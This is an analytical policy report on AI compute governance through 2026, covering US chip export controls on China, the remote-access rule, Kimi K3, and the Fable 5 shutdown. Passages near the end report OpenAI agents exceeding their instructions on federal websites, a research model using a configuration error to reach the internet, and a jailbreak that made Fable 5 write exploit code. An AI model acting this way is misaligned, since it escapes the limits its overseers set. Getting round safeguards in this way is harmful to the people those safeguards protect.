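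The formula assumes that training compute and efficiency alone determine capability, and that both grow at steady rates. It also assumes that the follower starts out as efficient as the leader, obtains new methods immediately and gains as much from them at its smaller scale. The real delay is longer if leaders hide their methods, or if Gundlach and colleagues are right that new methods help less at smaller scale. Distillation and open weights shorten it, because the follower does not have to develop the capability alone. The four-month gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was shorter than any delay in the table, which suggests that such shortcuts matter, although benchmarks may overstate followers' capabilities.

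The 13-fold yearly fall in price is not a suitable value for r, because it is a fall in the price of running a model, and r concerns the compute needed to train one. Using it would cut the 1.5-year delay to about 0.8 years. A company can make answers cheaper by distilling a large model it has already trained. Cheaper hardware and competition also lower the price. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a capability is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge extra until rivals catch up.

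*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these influences by looking only at open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices. It found that efficiency rose about threefold a year. The match with r = 3 is a coincidence, because this figure too is about running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the figure but attributes most of the gain to distillation, and warns against treating it as confirmation of similar figures for training.

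### Slowing the frontier and holding back followers

A government that limits the supply of chips would not necessarily slow the development of the best models at once, because the leading developers could buy chips that would otherwise go to other users. The five leading developers used only about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ran recommendation systems and smaller developers' models. A company with fast-growing revenue could outbid many of these users.

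The share of AI compute that frontier labs don't use is shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

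After that, frontier developers could expand only about as fast as total supply, so whoever controlled that supply would influence the frontier much more directly. Progress might slow even without government action. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Developers would still have existing chips and better methods, so progress would slow rather than stop. How much it slowed would depend on whether Barnett or Gundlach and colleagues are more accurate about methods.

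Withholding chips from a follower instead increases G and reduces g, so the follower takes longer to catch up, but it does not permanently prevent the follower from reaching a given capability. Even if the follower's compute never grew, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would overcome a tenfold disadvantage in 2.1 years. A government that controls chips can therefore keep a rival behind only while its own developers keep advancing.

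Control over computing infrastructure is even less effective at keeping a dangerous capability from everyone else, since efficiency gains eventually make it possible to train on ordinary hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that before then, regulators would have to keep lowering the compute threshold that triggers their rules, and developers could move dangerous training runs to small clusters that nobody monitors.

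## What US chip export controls did to Chinese AI

The American controls on chip exports to China are the nearest thing to an experiment in denying a country computing power. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips from a rival with many capable developers and plenty of money. The controls clearly left Chinese developers short of chips. It is far harder to establish how much worse this made their models, because Washington changed the rules almost every year, Chinese companies got many of the chips anyway, and no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

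### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips, according to *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The equipment mattered because China could otherwise have responded to a ban on imported chips by making more of its own.

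The 2022 rule restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia got around this by slowing that connection on versions for China, including the H800s that DeepSeek later used. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a new test based on performance density, which is computing power relative to the size of the chip. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were going through intermediaries, and restricted more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, with computing power low enough to stay within the new limits.

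In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and it also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies could still have bought chips freely, while many other countries would have had national caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the worldwide quota was never tested. In the same set of announcements, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

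Policy on individual chips changed direction even faster. The United States barred the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. This was a large concession, because the H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

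Under the text in the Federal Register, the concession capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sellers had to show that they were not diverting factory capacity from American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. China then blocked imports of the H200 at its border, according to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware). The period when American policy was most relaxed is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if China could buy freely.

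### The rule of November 2026

For most of this time, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent them abroad. In October 2023, BIS ruled that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for" a company headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether this covered a chip that stayed in Malaysia and did calculations for a Chinese customer. BIS had also advised in the past that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Soon after the 2023 rule, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

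On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to end this, and it took effect three days later. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This wording is unusual for an agency announcing its own rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets it as a sign that the administration was divided.

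The rule works through the companies that supply the hardware:

1. Before shipping advanced chips or servers to a data centre abroad, the supplier finds out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them.
2. It checks whether any computing power will go "to or for" a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, Russia and Iran are among these. A customer elsewhere also counts if it trains models for such a company or provides models to it.
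3. The supplier adds up the computing power involved, at that site and at any linked sites. If the total is above a threshold, it needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case.
4. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
5. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, the operator itself needs permission, even if the chips have been running there for years.

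The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounder figure of 750, taken from TechCrunch. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies about 36,000 TPP per chip.

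For a frontier developer, 750 H100s is very little computing power. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take them more than 50 years. DeepSeek needed more than twice as many chips just to serve its users in early 2025. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let an eligible buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, though that allowance covered buying chips, not renting them to Chinese companies.

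Some invented cases show where the line falls.

| Case | Computing power counted | Licence needed under the remote-access control? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese start-up rents 500 H100s in Norway | 7.9 million TPP | No |
| The start-up rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| A Swiss firm uses 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
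| A Chinese retailer uses 1,000 H100s in Norway only to recommend products | 15.8 million TPP | No, if the supplier reports the details |
| A German bank uses 5,000 H100s in Norway for its own models | None | No |

The retailer benefits from an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A system that generates anything new does not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception by allowing such services to continue without a licence for only 90 days.

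Sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, so a developer cannot easily stay below the threshold by spreading one training run, or one busy chatbot, over many small data centres.

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted there. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption does not cover the remote-access control, so an American cloud company cannot rent a large cluster in Europe to a Chinese developer without permission. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the rule is looser for the United Arab Emirates, where BIS will normally approve shipments and some pre-approved recipients need no licence.

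The rule gives data centres that already serve large Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the effective date as 19 November, so this period ends on 17 February 2027. The rule cannot yet have had much effect on Chinese models.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule. BIS argues that some of these arrangements were illegal all along, because exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had reminded exporters that chips "for" such companies needed licences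 wherever the chips went. Nvidia had reportedly told its data centre customers to keep Chinese companies below 49% of their capacity, which would have kept them just inside BIS's limit.

The rule can reach machines that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a change of customer can bring an installed chip under the rule. BIS cannot switch that chip off, but it can refuse the operator new ones. Operators need new chips every few years to stay competitive, so this is a serious threat to a large cloud company, but much less of one to a small firm that expects to close after one profitable contract.

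### What China can make for itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can replace only a small part of the supply lost to US export controls. Estimates put its output in 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia sells to many countries and Huawei sells mainly at home, so this figure doesn't measure how China's computing power compares with the rest of the world's. Chinese data centres are also small by American standards. The site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is about 7% of the size of the largest American one.

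The main obstacle for Chinese chipmakers is producing enough chips, not designing them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips already matched Nvidia's best in some respects, though Huawei made them in smaller volumes. Since the main foreign suppliers of high-bandwidth memory became off limits in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have had to rely on stockpiles, illegal imports or Chinese memory. They also lack ASML's most advanced machines.

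BIS has tightened the controls on equipment while relaxing those on chips. In August 2025 it ended an arrangement that let some foreign companies bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without a licence. It said they could keep existing factories running but not expand or upgrade them. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million worth of machines to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea years earlier, in 2021 and 2022.

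Because of the shortage, customers can wait up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, which summarises reporting by The Information.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers got large numbers of AI chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At the low end of its range, the share would be about a fifth, and at the high end, smuggled chips would outnumber those that China had imported legally or made itself.

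This uncertainty makes the policy hard to judge. If the low figure is right, the controls kept out most of what Chinese companies would have bought. If the high figure is right, China had more than twice as much computing power as its legal supply provided, and its success with AI models is much less surprising.

Chinese companies also gained access to advanced chips by renting them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and thought much of it was for Chinese companies. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported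 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-east Asia by November 2025.

Chinese developers' access to rented chips is easier to cut off than their access to smuggled ones. American officials cannot recall a chip that has been smuggled into China, but a rented chip is in a country that may cooperate with Washington, and its owner usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. If the rule works, it will reduce rented computing power first, giving Chinese developers more reason to smuggle chips.

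### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose performance set off a fall in American technology shares. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using American technology to build the model and threatened sanctions.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip from the advanced Blackwell generation, and had used GB300 systems in Thailand to train its models. He separately alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models on a large scale through a platform designed to avoid detection.

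The Information's sources described the hardware slightly differently. They said Moonshot had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because no single provider had enough Blackwell chips, and that its engineers had improved the connections between the data centres so the chips could work together. The two accounts are compatible if some of the Chinese providers' machines were in Thailand. Either way, Moonshot trained K3 on chips that the controls were supposed to keep from it.

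K3 is therefore strong evidence that the controls did not stop a determined Chinese developer from building an excellent model. But it is weak evidence that China can do without American chips, since Moonshot is reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips to train a larger successor, K4. If Kratsios is right about distillation, K3's quality also comes partly from computing power that Anthropic paid for, and no chip control could have prevented that.

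The shortage became obvious once people wanted to use the model. Moonshot relied heavily on H20s to run it, and within 48 hours of the launch the company ran out of capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers. Similar problems had arisen a year earlier, when users complained that Kimi K2 was slow and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same trouble. Moonshot was later in talks to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, mainly to run its models. That would be about 24 times the threshold in the November rule.

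Mint suggests that chip shortages help explain why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. A developer that cannot serve all its customers can let a better-equipped company serve them. The developer gains users and influence but gives up much of the revenue, which it could have spent on chips and experiments. Shortages are probably only part of the explanation, since Chinese developers may also have other reasons, such as winning the trust of foreign customers.

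### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models in 2026. This is the best available measure of the gap between Chinese and American AI, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. Tom's Hardware similarly describes China's open-weight models as only months behind the American frontier.

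These figures approximate the gap between the two countries, and the true gap could easily be a few months longer or shorter. They leave out any closed Chinese model that is better than the open ones. They also date each model from its release, so they don't count models that a company has built but not yet released. A model that does well on public tests may be weaker at unfamiliar work, particularly if its developer trained it on the outputs of a stronger model.

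To know what the controls achieved, one would need to know how far behind Chinese models would have been without them, which even a perfect measurement of the actual gap would not show.

The effect of the controls is especially hard to isolate because the first ones came about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American and Chinese companies had hardly begun to compete over such products before then, so there is no useful earlier trend to extrapolate. American developers also had far more money to spend on computing power, and some of that advantage would have existed without the controls.

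The controls also led Chinese developers to work harder on efficiency, because chips were scarce. Some of what they learned would have come later, or not at all, if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Meanwhile, American companies could buy chips that might otherwise have gone to China. A comparison that changed only the number of chips in China would miss both effects.

The controls could have slowed Chinese models by too little to detect. Suppose they raised the American advantage in computing power from fivefold to tenfold. If methods improve threefold a year and China's computing power grows by half each year, the delay formula implies that China would need about 1.5 years to match a given American model instead of 1.1. Halving China's relative computing power would therefore add about five months to the delay. That is roughly the size of the whole gap that Epoch AI measured,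 and not much more than the likely error in that measurement.

An American lead of a few months could exist whether the export controls had a substantial effect or almost none. People who cite the lead as proof that the controls failed assume it would have been the same without them, while those who cite it as proof of success assume it would have been smaller.

### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

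The strongest evidence for supporters of the controls is China's shortage of chips. To get enough computing power, Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them thousands of kilometres away and link separate data centres, which they would hardly do if Huawei could supply what they needed. The shortage limits how many customers they can serve and how many experiments they can run. This fits RAND's earlier argument that computing power matters more for the scale of a country's AI industry than for the quality of its best model.

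Opponents argue that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. If Alibaba and ByteDance cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei. Those sales pay for new factories, and the customers' engineers write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's CUDA. After a few years, China may have a chip industry that the United States can no longer cut off. President Trump made a similar argument in November 2026, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has also favoured selling chips to China, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has been more hawkish.

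Buyers are already waiting up to six months for servers with Chinese chips, which suggests that Huawei and its suppliers cannot make enough for the customers they have. Keeping Nvidia out would help Huawei grow if it lacked customers, but while supply is this short, selling H200s to China would add to the country's computing power now and take few sales from Huawei. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are probably holding Huawei back more than the controls on Nvidia's chips are helping it.

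That could change as China builds more factories. Guaranteed demand makes it safer to invest in memory and chipmaking machines, and these investments take years to produce results. Farrell and Newman give the example of Germany, which turned to wireless because Britain controlled the undersea cables. This example shows why a country might accept years of inferior equipment in return for independence.

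China's behaviour weakens the claim that American chip sales would prevent its push for self-reliance. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, and when Washington allowed the H200, Beijing stopped it at the border. A government that wanted to keep relying on Nvidia would have done neither. The early controls may have persuaded Chinese leaders that they could not rely on American suppliers. If so, the push for self-reliance is partly a result of the controls. Even so, allowing these sales did not reverse that push.

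On the evidence up to December 2026, the controls have greatly reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, and Chinese chipmakers have not made up the difference. It is still unclear whether the controls will also have created a stronger competitor by the 2030s.

### China's counter-measures

China has chokepoints of its own. In December 2024 it retaliated against wider American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of the world's natural graphite and 36% of the world's mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences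 to export seven rare earth elements, and it broadened those controls in October.

The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed a truce that autumn, and China suspended both the mineral ban and the wider rare earth controls for a year. China kept the underlying system, so it can bring the restrictions back quickly. Exporters still need general licences, and sales to American military users remain illegal, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

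The United States has also held back on export controls. In September 2025 BIS expanded its blacklist to cover any company at least half owned by firms already on it, which would have closed an obvious loophole. It later suspended the rule and has since extended the suspension, as PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports.

The remote-access rule tested this restraint. BIS released it two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised counter-measures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* adds that the ministry considered the rule contrary to understandings between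 the two leaders. Yet a week later China extended the suspension of its mineral ban. It may want to keep the ban as a threat, since enforcing it would give American companies a stronger reason to find other suppliers.

The threat has not persuaded Washington to give up its chip controls. After the summit, Trump said that China should get only "older chips". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that in a television interview that week he suggested Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would permanently keep Chinese developers about a generation behind in legally bought hardware, if they still wanted to buy it.

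The tariff truce and China's pause on the wider rare earth controls both end on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of the mineral ban ends on 27 January. Both dates fall before data centres abroad must have a licence to keep serving large Chinese customers.

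## Whether governments or companies command the infrastructure

US chip controls work only if companies carry them out. Nvidia has to refuse prohibited sales, and data centre operators have to check who their customers are. The same is true of almost any condition a government might attach to computing power, so a government's control depends heavily on whether the companies that own and use the machines can refuse to comply.

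Companies start from a strong position. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and private developers decide what to train on it, how long to train and when to release the result. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Under the American review scheme of June 2026, developers offer the government access to a model shortly before they share it with outside partners, so officials may never see a model that a company keeps for its own use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants developers to disclose any sufficiently capable system, whatever its stage of development.

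Governments also depend on developers to enforce limits on who uses a model, because only the developer can monitor users, judge their intentions and step in. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this makes developers gatekeepers of a strategically important technology, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

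### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a cyberattack involving OpenAI's models hit the AI start-up Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. The pause applied to models it was preparing for release and covered their reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and moved its safety research first.

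The company also wrote its own rule for future pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run.

This monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If the monitoring covered all of OpenAI's work, a fixed number of chips would do 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, as much as before. A developer whose compute grows threefold a year would make up the difference in about two months (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.17 years). The real delay should be shorter, since the monitoring covers only the riskiest work.

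In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, just after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In October the company described another cause of the pause, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

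OpenAI decided when to pause training of its latest models and which safeguards were good enough to resume it. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). He did not, and perhaps could not, prevent OpenAI's pause.

But OpenAI controlled only its own pace. In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and it carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company was stopping altogether. A developer that pauses for two weeks falls about two weeks behind its rivals, and a longer pause would probably let one of them take the lead. The frontier companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing", which suggests they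 see the same difficulty. OpenAI was also under outside pressure, since lawmakers and technical experts were already calling on the industry to slow down.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence that companies are not supreme comes from June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

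Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, so the government learned of the problem from another company with a stake in the outcome.

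At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

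Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its older models running.

The two sides gave different accounts of why this had happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. It later tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, and reported that all could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

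Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. He restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

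Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help them, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The government thus used its legal power to obtain computing power it did not own.

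A single letter thus took a leading model off the world market for 19 days and affected how its maker would release the next ones. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that governments rather than companies will now decide whether a model is too dangerous (*Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). His conclusion fits what happened to Fable 5, but officials can make such decisions only about models they know of.

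### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell one company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China. It had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mondaq:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
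- Export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly. It concerns a few named countries, but Lutnick's order applied to Canadians and Britons as well.

More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code.

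For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a "deemed export", in which giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as sending it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 receives neither source code nor weights. The government could argue that a foreign developer might distil the model from enough of its answers. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

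*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government a better chance. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the government would then have to explain why it restricted every answer, including help with homework. It would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

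An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had already obeyed the order within hours, while disputing the facts. It had reasons to comply besides the threat of penalties. It relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult during an open fight with the administration, as Fortune (2026) observed. The government can get a company in that position to follow an order of doubtful legality until the two sides reach a settlement.

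### What made the shutdown possible

Lutnick's order worked quickly because the US government had authority over Anthropic, and Anthropic served the models from machines it controlled and could withdraw them from everyone at once. Other cases, all hypothetical except the first, illustrate what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

| Case | Can Washington compel the developer? | Can the developer withdraw the model? | Likely result of an order |
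|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | The model disappears within hours |
| An American developer has published the weights | Yes | No | The developer stops distributing the model, but existing copies keep running |
| A Chinese developer runs a closed model in China | No | Yes | The model stays available |
| A Chinese developer runs a closed model on an American cloud | No, but Washington can compel the cloud company | Yes | Service stops until the developer finds other machines |
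| A Chinese developer has published the weights | No | No | The model stays available |

Who owned the hardware mattered less than one might expect. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which rents nearly all its computing power, instead of to the cloud companies that own the machines. He could have sent the same letter if the machines had been abroad, because Anthropic is an American company. Hardware would become the government's main means of control only in the fourth case, where it has no power over the developer.

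The American lead in computing power made the order less risky for Washington. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*) that no other country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration hesitate. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to other models, but the strongest of those were American too.

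If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, copies could have been running in many countries by the time Lutnick wrote three days later. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Users would still have needed a data centre to run the model, so an order to American cloud companies might well have put it out of reach of small criminal groups. But the order would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence agency with its own machines, and the Miami Herald reported that Lutnick's stated concern was military-intelligence users in China and Russia.

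### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments had not been accused of anything, but they also lost access to the models. Some had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the episode showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". European lawmakers began to talk about an American "kill switch".

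Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington did not design the order as a weapon against Europe, whether it was justified or disproportionate. That is probably right, since American users lost access too. But hospitals and banks abroad still have to plan for the possibility that an American official will switch off their software for reasons unrelated to them.

The administration's policy shows that it understands this risk. A week before the shutdown, it issued a national security memorandum that bars any company from having the ability to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Washington then made Anthropic do to allied governments what it would not let any supplier do to the United States.

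Using this power repeatedly could weaken it. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop alternatives. Leicht thinks Chinese open-weight models will be an attractive back-up for some uses. The EU had launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier in June, before Lutnick's letter, so the shutdown strengthened an existing effort. To produce a real alternative, Europe would need chips and data centres that it mostly lacks.

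### From voluntary review to licensing

Ten days before the shutdown, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out anything of the kind. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review of new models was to work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
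2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part was to be voluntary, and the order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

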